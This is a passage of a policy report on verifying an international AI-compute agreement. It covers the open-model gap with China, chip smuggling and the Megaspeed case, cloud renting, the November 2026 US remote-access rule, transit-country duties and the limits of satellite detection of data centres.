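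Other measures give a longer delay. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private tests probably better measure how it handles new problems.

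A short delay is also weak evidence of how well Chinese chips work for training, because Chinese companies still use Nvidia chips that they imported, rented abroad or obtained through smugglers. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has since begun working with Huawei to design future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*, so this obstacle may not last.

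Another possible reason for the small gap is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that, according to one unnamed US official, Washington regarded distillation as the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

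Moonshot attributes the gains in its earlier Kimi K3 to its own innovations in the model's architecture, but a company can use both original architecture and distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a sympathetic Chinese commentary, adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This is weak evidence against distillation, since Moonshot could have collected answers from Anthropic's models earlier or found ways around the defences. The same commentary notes that Chinese developers released only fast, cheap models between late July and K3.1 Pro's release in October, while American companies released a series of flagships. Either scarce chips or the new defences would explain that pattern.

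How much Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation matters for an agreement. If much of their rapid progress comes from distilling American models, they would slow down once American companies stopped releasing better ones. If it comes mainly from their own research, a pause that excluded China could give China the lead within months.

Chip scarcity probably affects the number of models and users more than the quality of the best model. A company can concentrate its chips on one important training run, but that leaves fewer for experiments and customers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the long-term future of open models to depend more on economics than on ability. A company that can't serve many customers will find it harder to pay for the next model.

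### China's controls on materials

China can respond to chip controls by withholding rare earths and other materials. In February 2025 it began requiring export licences for tungsten, indium and three other metals. In April, after the United States raised tariffs, it added seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Deliveries slowed so much that several carmakers stopped production lines within two months.

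In October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced much broader rules that resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. Officials would decide case by case whether to license materials for making chips at 14 nanometres or finer, or for AI research with possible military uses. A fab in Taiwan or Arizona could therefore have needed the Chinese government's approval for some of its supplies.

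Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, but kept the licensing system from April. For a year, the United States suspended a new rule extending its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China used its controls against a single supplier country by banning exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military purposes.

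The rare-earth rules helped China get an American export control suspended within weeks, though the truce also covered tariffs and other disputes. Chipmakers use small amounts of rare earths and could stockpile them, so the pressure on a suppliers' club would come mostly from car and weapons manufacturers, which would lose a lot from an embargo and gain little from an AI agreement. A government that wants to withhold chips from China for many years would first need stockpiles of rare earths and refineries outside China.

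### An agreement meant to slow China

The other suppliers can keep China far behind the United States in total computing power until at least 2028, and probably until 2030. Their influence is now greatest in memory. To keep China behind, they would have to stop HBM from reaching it, continue to withhold EUV machines, and restrict the equipment CXMT needs to expand.

But they could not hold China to a fixed limit on training. The 240,000 Ascend chips with Chinese HBM equal about 120,000 H100s. At half their peak speed, the chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about ten days and a 10^27 FLOP run in 96 days. None of the treaty proposals that specify a limit would allow training above 10^27 FLOP. If Huawei's software reduced the chips to a third of that speed, the larger run would still take less than ten months. DeepSeek's failure with R2 suggests that such a run would be difficult at first,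 but a ban can't rely on that difficulty because Chinese engineers might solve the software problems.

China's share of world output is small partly because Nvidia makes so many chips. If the members of an agreement stopped or capped production, Chinese factories would start to catch up. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, two years of Huawei's output would exceed the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia was due to make in 2026. An agreement could therefore leave China out if its members kept making chips quickly, but this would work poorly if they agreed to stop.

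### An agreement that China joins

If China took part in an agreement, inspectors would have fairly few plants to cover: the advanced fabs of SMIC and Huawei, the memory plants of CXMT and XMC, and those of the companies that package the chips. The plants' records would matter more in China than in other countries, because outside estimates of China's advanced wafer capacity differ by a factor of two or more.

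Counting HBM is a useful way to check production in Taiwan and South Korea, but it would miss many Chinese chips. Half the Ascend units in Epoch AI's estimate use slower memory, which inspectors could not easily distinguish from the ordinary memory in phones and computers. Inspectors would have to count processors at SMIC and finished chips at the packaging plants. China would also need to declare its stocks of foreign dies and memory, because SMIC's past factory records would not include them.

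Small errors in counting chips would still matter under a strict limit on training compute. If 1% of Huawei's 2026 output went missing, those chips would have the computing power of 8,800 H100s. They could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 32 hours, but a 10^26 FLOP run would take more than four months.

The other countries probably have the most to offer China before 2028, while its developers are short of memory and its best chips are years behind Nvidia's. Access to current Nvidia chips in monitored data centres would be very valuable to companies such as Tencent and DeepSeek. Beijing might still refuse, as it did with the H200, if it thought imports would weaken its own chipmakers. By 2030 China may have enough memory, stacked processors and perhaps a working EUV machine, which would make the same offer a much weaker incentive.

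## Transit countries, smuggling and rented computing power

A state that cannot make enough AI chips can try to use chips made in other countries. Traders can divert chips to it through a third country, and its developers can rent chips in data centres abroad. The American export controls on China are the only large test of whether governments can police either route.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

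Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and estimate how many others went unnoticed. CNAS (2025) did this with a probabilistic model, which estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median estimate, smuggled chips provided about 10% of China's new training capacity that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

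Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips were smuggled by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, but Epoch AI expects the true total to be higher because much smuggling goes undetected.

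The more recent estimate by Nanos and colleagues is more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. This is within Epoch AI's range, though Nanos and colleagues' estimate may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

For comparison, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts worldwide sales from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The last column shows the smuggled chips as a multiple of the 12,000 H100s needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days.

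| Epoch AI's estimate | H100-equivalents smuggled | Share of world sales | Multiple of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5% | 24 |
| Median | 660,000 | 3.3% | 55 |
| High | 1.6 million | 8% | 133 |

A country that only wants to keep its rival behind can tolerate a loss of 3%, but an agreement with a fixed limit on training would fail at that rate. To keep the total leak below 12,000 chips, the parties could have lost no more than 0.06% of world sales over those four years. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 120 chips are enough to break, they could have lost no more than 0.0006%.

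Even if the percentage of chips that leak stays the same, the computing power lost grows every year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world makes about 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026, a 3.3% leak would be nearly 1.2 million of them that year.

An agreement might stop more smuggling than US export controls have. The United States has enforced those controls mostly alone, without a chip registry or compulsory location checks, against traders in countries that had no duty to help. But those traders wanted profit, whereas a government with a secret AI project would have intelligence services and more patience, and would need far fewer chips. If China joined an agreement and could buy chips for monitored data centres, much of the commercial demand behind today's smuggling would disappear. Inspectors would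 then have fewer cases to find, but the remaining smugglers would be more capable.

### The Super Micro case and Megaspeed

One of the largest known cases involves servers from Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a former contractor. On 8 December the US Department of Justice announced that Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, had also been charged (*Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The alleged scheme covered servers worth more than $2.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that would buy up to 80,000 chips, nearly seven times as many as a 10^26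 FLOP training run needs.

The contractor pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for subverting its checks on customers.

The indictment alleges that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and its customers, then coordinated the servers' shipment to China. This allegation is the most direct link so far between Megaspeed and diversion. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and the company says its business is lawful. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told Congress that he had seen no evidence of such diversion.

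The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, agents from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

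Super Micro, which supplies servers containing Nvidia chips, says it blocked its customer Megaspeed in February 2025, about four months before Nvidia did. If that is right, a shared registry could have alerted Nvidia within days.

The indictment came a year and a half after the inspection. That is a normal pace for a criminal case, since prosecutors need evidence that will convince a jury, but it is too slow for an agreement on AI. Twelve thousand H100s could complete five runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. The parties would therefore need a lower standard of proof for freezing deliveries or demanding to see the chips than a criminal conviction requires.

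Investigators also need protection from political and commercial pressure. House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department what influence Nvidia had over the Megaspeed investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), though their inquiry has only begun. Every government that polices chips will have to investigate companies that matter to its economy, which is an argument for letting foreign inspectors see the same records as its own investigators.

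### Where chips change hands

Singapore's response shows how a transit country's law can differ from the supplier's. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that investigations continue, and that Singapore's police found no offence but warned Megaspeed's former chief executive and barred her from returning. Breaking American export law is generally not in itself a crime in Singapore, so prosecutors need a local offence. In another case, they brought fraud charges.

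AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that in November a company director became the fifth person charged in that case over false statements made when buying servers. His 41 charges cover 917 servers. If each held eight H100-class chips, a common arrangement, the total was 7,336 chips, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 38 hours or a 10^26 FLOP run in five months. Fraud law applies only when someone has lied to a supplier, so a dealer who told the truth, or who bought from a careless seller, might have committed no offence.

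A transit country that wanted to help would start by making unlicensed re-export a separate crime. This matters most in resale hubs, where chips change owners. The original supplier may know only the first buyer, but that buyer can sell to a second company in the same country, which can then sell abroad. A re-export law would require permission for each of these sales, including domestic ones, and would make each seller check who owned the buyer and update the registry. Without such a law, customs officers have little reason to stop a shipment whose papers are in order.

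Officials get their last chance to inspect goods at ports and airports. They cannot open every crate, and AI servers look much like other servers, so they rely on records to choose which shipments to examine. Trade data can help. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese importers had little reason to hide the servers from their own customs service, since buying them broke American law but not Chinese law.

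The gap of $3.2 billion would pay for at most about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. This caution is justified because customs services often record imports by country of origin and exports by their next stop, so a legal server sent through Hong Kong could appear in one set of figures and not the other. Researchers cannot tell from the published totals whether smuggling explains the gap, but two governments could find out by sharing records of individual shipments and matching dates, weights and serial numbers.

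The US embassy's pilot platform for verifying cargo in Panama is an early attempt at better records. Panama's canal and ports handle a lot of transshipped cargo, so it would help customs officers there to check whether a container's papers match its history. The benefit for AI chips may be small, because expensive electronics often travel by air and neither the Super Micro case nor the Singapore fraud case is known to have involved Panama. The pilot is more useful as a test of whether shippers and customs services in different countries can keep a common record. If they can, governments could extend the system to airports in South-East Asia, where it would matter more.

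Chips can be hard to track through assembly plants because they arrive as components and leave inside servers. Customs records may list the chips on the way in but only the servers on the way out, so the plant's own records have to connect the two. Governments would require the assembler to register which chips went into which server, keep faulty chips for inspection and report missing ones. Malaysia already handles a large share of South Korea's exported memory, so inspectors would probably want a permanent office there.

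Most chips end up in data centres, where a host government can let inspectors count them. As with Belfield's random audits, the inspectors need not check every machine. If a data centre declares 1,000 servers but has sold 100 of them, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing, and the visit would take a day or two. The checks work only if the inspectors choose the servers themselves and the owner has no time to borrow replacements, so the host country's law has to allow unannounced visits. A joint check like the one at Megaspeed, which American agents could carry out only with Singapore's cooperation, is a weaker form of inspection.

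| Place | What can go wrong | What the government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Resale hub | Ownership passes to a buyer the supplier never checked | License every resale and prosecute unlicensed ones |
| Port or airport | Servers leave for an undeclared destination | Share records of individual shipments and examine suspicious ones |
| Server assembly plant | Chips disappear between delivery and the finished server | Register the chips in each server and admit inspectors |
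| Data-centre host | Owners remove chips or rent them to forbidden users | Allow surprise counts and require checks on customers |

These duties cost a transit country money and business. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) identifies Malaysian data-centre projects that depend on Chinese demand as especially exposed to American restrictions. Thailand is in a similar position, with a pipeline of data-centre projects worth 750 billion baht (more than $20 billion). Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand's 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) predicts that the pressure will come more from limits on serving Chinese companies than from the chip trade. Such governments have little reason to look hard for violations unless cooperation brings them something, such as a reliable supply of chips.

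### Renting chips across a border

A foreign developer that cannot import chips can still rent them over the internet. It uploads its code and data, trains the model on the provider's chips, and downloads the result without anything passing through customs. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes.

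American law long left this route open. In 2009 BIS published an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips from a data centre in a third country even if shipping it those chips required a licence.

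Chinese companies have rented Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, INF Tech rented 2,300 through an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent secured 15,000 through contracts worth $1.2 billion with Datasection, a Japanese provider. Even if each Blackwell chip were only as fast as an H100, 15,000 of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 77 days. Tencent's deal was with a provider from Japan, a close American ally, so watching the known smuggling routes would not have revealed it.

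Renting could also supply much more computing power than smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available for commercial rent. That is almost 14 times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, but it is an upper bound on what Chinese companies could have used, and most of that capacity served other customers.

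Renting has an advantage for enforcement because the provider keeps the chips. It knows where they are and can identify the customer, measure usage and cut off access in seconds. Smuggled chips allow none of these controls, so the parties to an agreement that covered cloud providers might prefer outsiders to rent chips in monitored data centres. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would allow such renting for the same reason. The main risks are unmonitored providers and customers who split their work among several providers so that each sees only part of it.

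The lower the training limit, the harder it would be for providers to spot a forbidden run. A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 28 million H100-hours. At $3 an hour, it would cost about $84 million, and few customers spend that much without attracting attention. A 10^24 FLOP run would cost about $840,000, which an ordinary start-up might spend. With a low limit, providers would have to pool customer records across companies and countries, and someone would have to check what the larger customers were running.

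### The American rule of November 2026

The US government tried to close much of this gap with an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50). The bureau filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule has four main parts.

| Part | What it does | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
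| Five countries | Requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting |
| Remote access | Requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |
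| Fabs and packaging plants | Makes it harder for designers from certain countries to show that an advanced processor is not a restricted AI chip | Approved and authorised designers |
| Biden-era diffusion rule | Formally repeals it, including its licence requirement for most of the world | Some earlier controls remain |

Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will serve such customers above the threshold. The rule does not restrict the act of renting. Wiley likewise concludes that it narrows the old exemption for cloud services without abolishing it. News accounts differ on this point, and AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access to powerful chips as an export. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a flat ban. Since January 2026, BIS has handled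 some direct sales to China, including Nvidia's H200, in the same way under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The condition also applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre bought chips for local customers and later begins to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner or operator must then get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase, and to American chips built into a foreign product. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat of losing future chips should worry an expanding company more than one that has all the chips it wants.

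The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790,000,000 units with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 each. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

760 H100s running at half their peak speed would take more than four years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, but only 15 days to complete a 10^24 FLOP run. The rule suits its purpose of keeping Chinese companies from training leading models abroad, but it would not enforce the strict limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

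A company could try to stay below the threshold by renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites. To prevent this, the rule counts "linked data centres" together if they share resources and work over a network as one system. It is less clear what happens if a customer rents from unrelated providers and coordinates the work itself, since no single provider would see the whole operation. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be a focus of the public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

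The exemption for recommender systems creates another problem, because the chips that recommend videos on a social network can also train a language model. Someone therefore has to check how the chips are used. The rule leaves this mainly to the companies, which must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. An agreement between rivals would need independent inspectors to do the checking.

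The rule also appears not to cover data centres in the United States. It refers to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia never goes abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent directly from American ones. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would cover both foreign and American data centres by redefining exports to include remote access. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the bill is necessary to secure BIS's authority over cloud computing, and adds that the House version could extend to software services such as AI models.

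Under the rule, a company in any of the five countries, such as Malaysia, needs American permission to receive the chips, but the rule doesn't require the country's government to share customs records or admit inspectors. BIS threatens governments that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status in the American export-control system. These threats can make a government act against well-known smugglers, but they are less likely to produce a competent inspectorate that shares damaging findings about its own country's companies, since those findings could lead to the penalties.

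American companies can still build data centres in all five countries if the exporters report the shipments. That makes sense as American policy, because BIS can enforce its rules against those companies in the United States. The other parties to an international agreement would want to count these chips too.

SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. It thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run finished models overseas. If they did, demand for smuggled chips in China could rise as rented supply fell. The rule's success would then depend on how well the five countries police their borders.

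### Which transit countries have to join

When a government closes one route, trade moves to another. The rule lists Brazil as well as four South-East Asian countries, and it lets the commerce secretary add more. A treaty that named today's hubs would soon be out of date. The basic protection therefore has to apply to every sale, with suppliers shipping only to countries that license re-exports, share customs records, admit inspectors and prosecute violations. A new hub that refused these terms would receive no more chips and could divert only those it already held.

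This works well for a country that only passes goods on. Panama or any other transit point needs only to cooperate, because other routes can replace it. A trading company can move its office to another country within weeks, but it would gain little if the new country had to meet the same conditions before receiving any chips.

Stopping deliveries to a country with large data centres leaves its installed chips in place. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a country should therefore have to become a full party before it holds about 12,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would then have a treaty right to enter its data centres, and the government could not withdraw that right during a trade dispute. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be 120 chips, and almost any country with a modern data centre would have to join or send its chips elsewhere.

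Malaysia should be a party from the start under either limit. It assembles AI hardware, hosts a growing data-centre industry and, based on trade data, is a probable source of diverted servers. If it refused to join, suppliers could move the assembly work elsewhere but could not remove the chips already in its data centres.

Another reason for Singapore to join at the start is that the contracts, bank records and witnesses from past sales would remain there even if the trade moved away. Inspectors would need them to trace chips that disappeared before the agreement began. Singapore's police and courts also have more experience with chip smuggling cases than those of most other transit countries. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company at the centre of the controversy has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. An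 inspectorate would want to verify such an audit itself, which would require help from every country where the company's chips are supposed to be.

Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil could begin as cooperating countries if the training limit is high, and become parties as their data centres approach the 12,000 mark. Thailand might reach that mark soon if companies build the projects already planned. The United Arab Emirates, which has sought large numbers of American chips, should have to join before the chips arrive. Japan has to be a party anyway because of its materials and machines, and the Datasection contracts are a reason to inspect its cloud providers as well as its factories.

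## Chips already in use and the falling number needed

Supply controls apply only to chips that factories have yet to ship. The chips already in data centres could be used to exceed any proposed training limit many times over. The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling, so the parties to an agreement would have to find smaller and smaller groups of existing chips.

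### How much of the stock researchers have located

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips. They report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to their owners and had catalogued the data centres that house 15%.

The 20.2 million figure from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so inspectors who counted every chip would get a different total. The difference is large in China, which has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

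The 15% coverage figure is out of date. It appears to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites in November 2025. Later coverage figures are in *Largest AI Data Center*, for March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, for September. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

| Date | Sites in the catalogue | H100-equivalents located | Share of world total |
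|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 2.5 million of about 15 million | about 15% |
| March 2026 | Not stated | 5.2 million of 20.2 million | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | Not stated | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | roughly 17 million of 37 million | 46% |

The 17 million and 37 million are rough estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, the 99 sites can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computers. The five largest have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If the rest are similar, all 99 have about 17 million, and the world total is about 37 million. That leaves 20 million unlocated, up from 12.5 million in November 2025, even though the catalogue covers three times the share of the world total that it did a year ago.

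Most of the unlocated computing power is probably not secret. The catalogue concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and its researchers, unlike a government, cannot order anyone to declare their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner into 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million elsewhere. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips among the owners outside China. Many of these owners would be easy to identify, but Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million H100-equivalents would still be unaccounted for. That is more than 80 times the 12,000 H100s that can complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days.

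Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell inspectors where it is, and some chips are not in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, while the other 4 million were on their way to data centres or waiting for installation. Inspectors counting chips on the day an agreement began would have to include server factories and warehouses, such as those in Hong Kong holding the H200s that Beijing has not let in. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that several Chinese internet companies had nevertheless obtained about 10,000 H200s each.

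### Which countries host the most

The United States has received 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and 78% of that sold in the first half of 2026, according to 何. The estimates come from customs records, which work well here because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. China's share of about 10% fits other evidence. Chinese companies legally bought 1.12 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that another 660,000 were smuggled. Together, these make up about 9% of the total at the end of 2025.

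The remaining 18% is spread over many countries. If the world total is 37 million, they host about 6.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 500 clusters of 12,000. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, puts Europe's share at about 5%. One data centre in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, has a capacity of 473 megawatts, which ranked it fifth in the world in an earlier version of Epoch AI's *Data centers*. If it has as much computing power per megawatt as the largest American sites, it can hold about half a million H100-equivalents.

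Under a 10^26 FLOP limit, countries with more than about 12,000 H100-equivalents would have to join. Besides Malaysia, that probably includes several European countries that no one lists as essential suppliers. China's existing chips alone would require it to join, although its known sites are much smaller than America's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the largest American site. That is about 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

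If the country hosting AI chips won't cooperate, the government of the country where their owner is based may be able to help. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including some in data centres abroad. The United States could order these companies to report their foreign chips, but only the host country can admit inspectors. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) similarly distinguishes where companies are based from where they operate, across the whole supply chain. It records nine positions for companies based in Switzerland but only one for activities on Swiss territory, and one position for companies based in Vietnam but four for activities there. It warns that neither hosting a company's headquarters nor hosting its operations is enough to give a government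 control.

Monitoring the leading AI developers would also miss most of the chips already in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence division and SpaceXAI used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 30% of the total. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, place advertisements or serve cloud customers. Those chips could be used to train a large model, even if their owners have no interest in doing so.

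### How small a data centre outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that observers can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. A site that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

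A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but these still show only the outside of a site, and the host country can bar the aircraft from its airspace.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to run 100 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, but there are many more above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of electricity. Even a steady 10-megawatt load might come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

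The evidence for the satellite limit is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. It identified every one above 10 megawatts and missed the smaller ones, of which there were only four. As they point out, this shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but doesn't establish the smallest site that can be detected. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the program did.

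The estimate may also be too optimistic. Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a large country, and Epoch AI says its own searches may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. It also notes that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips, though it expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. The 10,000 figure also depends on nobody trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

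Satellite detection depends on a site's power and cooling, so the number of H100-equivalents a site can have before it becomes easy to see will rise as chips become more efficient. At the largest American site, 10 megawatts already supports nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents. If the next generation of chips does twice as much work per watt, the limit could rise to about 24,000.

### Training time on old chips

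The 12,000-chip figure assumes that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Many training runs are less efficient. With 16-bit arithmetic the peak is half as high, and a developer who achieves 40% of it gets about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. On 16 H100s, a 10^24 FLOP run would then take:

10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

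Suppose better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations. A model that used to take 10^24 FLOP to train would then take 10^23, and one that took 10^26 would take 10^25.

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | Same model after a tenfold gain | 10^26 FLOP | Same model after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 6 months | 500 years | 50 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 29 days | 79 years | 8 years |
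| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 8 years | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 hours | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 29 days | 3 days |

A tenfold gain in efficiency would weaken a strict agreement most. The 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could then train an equivalent of the forbidden model in six months. The agreement would still require approval for the run, but no inspector would be monitoring those chips.

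A looser agreement would have a different problem, because training sites would become harder to detect as training became more efficient. At this slower speed, finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, and satellites would probably find a site that large. After a tenfold gain in training efficiency, 2,900 H100s could train an equally capable model, and satellites would probably miss a site that small.

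### How fast algorithms are improving

If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as the estimate cited by CNAS suggests, it falls tenfold in a little over two years. Progress may now be faster. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

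METR measured what models can do, which can improve through more efficient training or through more chips. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge it. But if efficiency is also improving twice as fast as before, the next tenfold gain would take only about 13 months, less time than governments usually need to negotiate a treaty.

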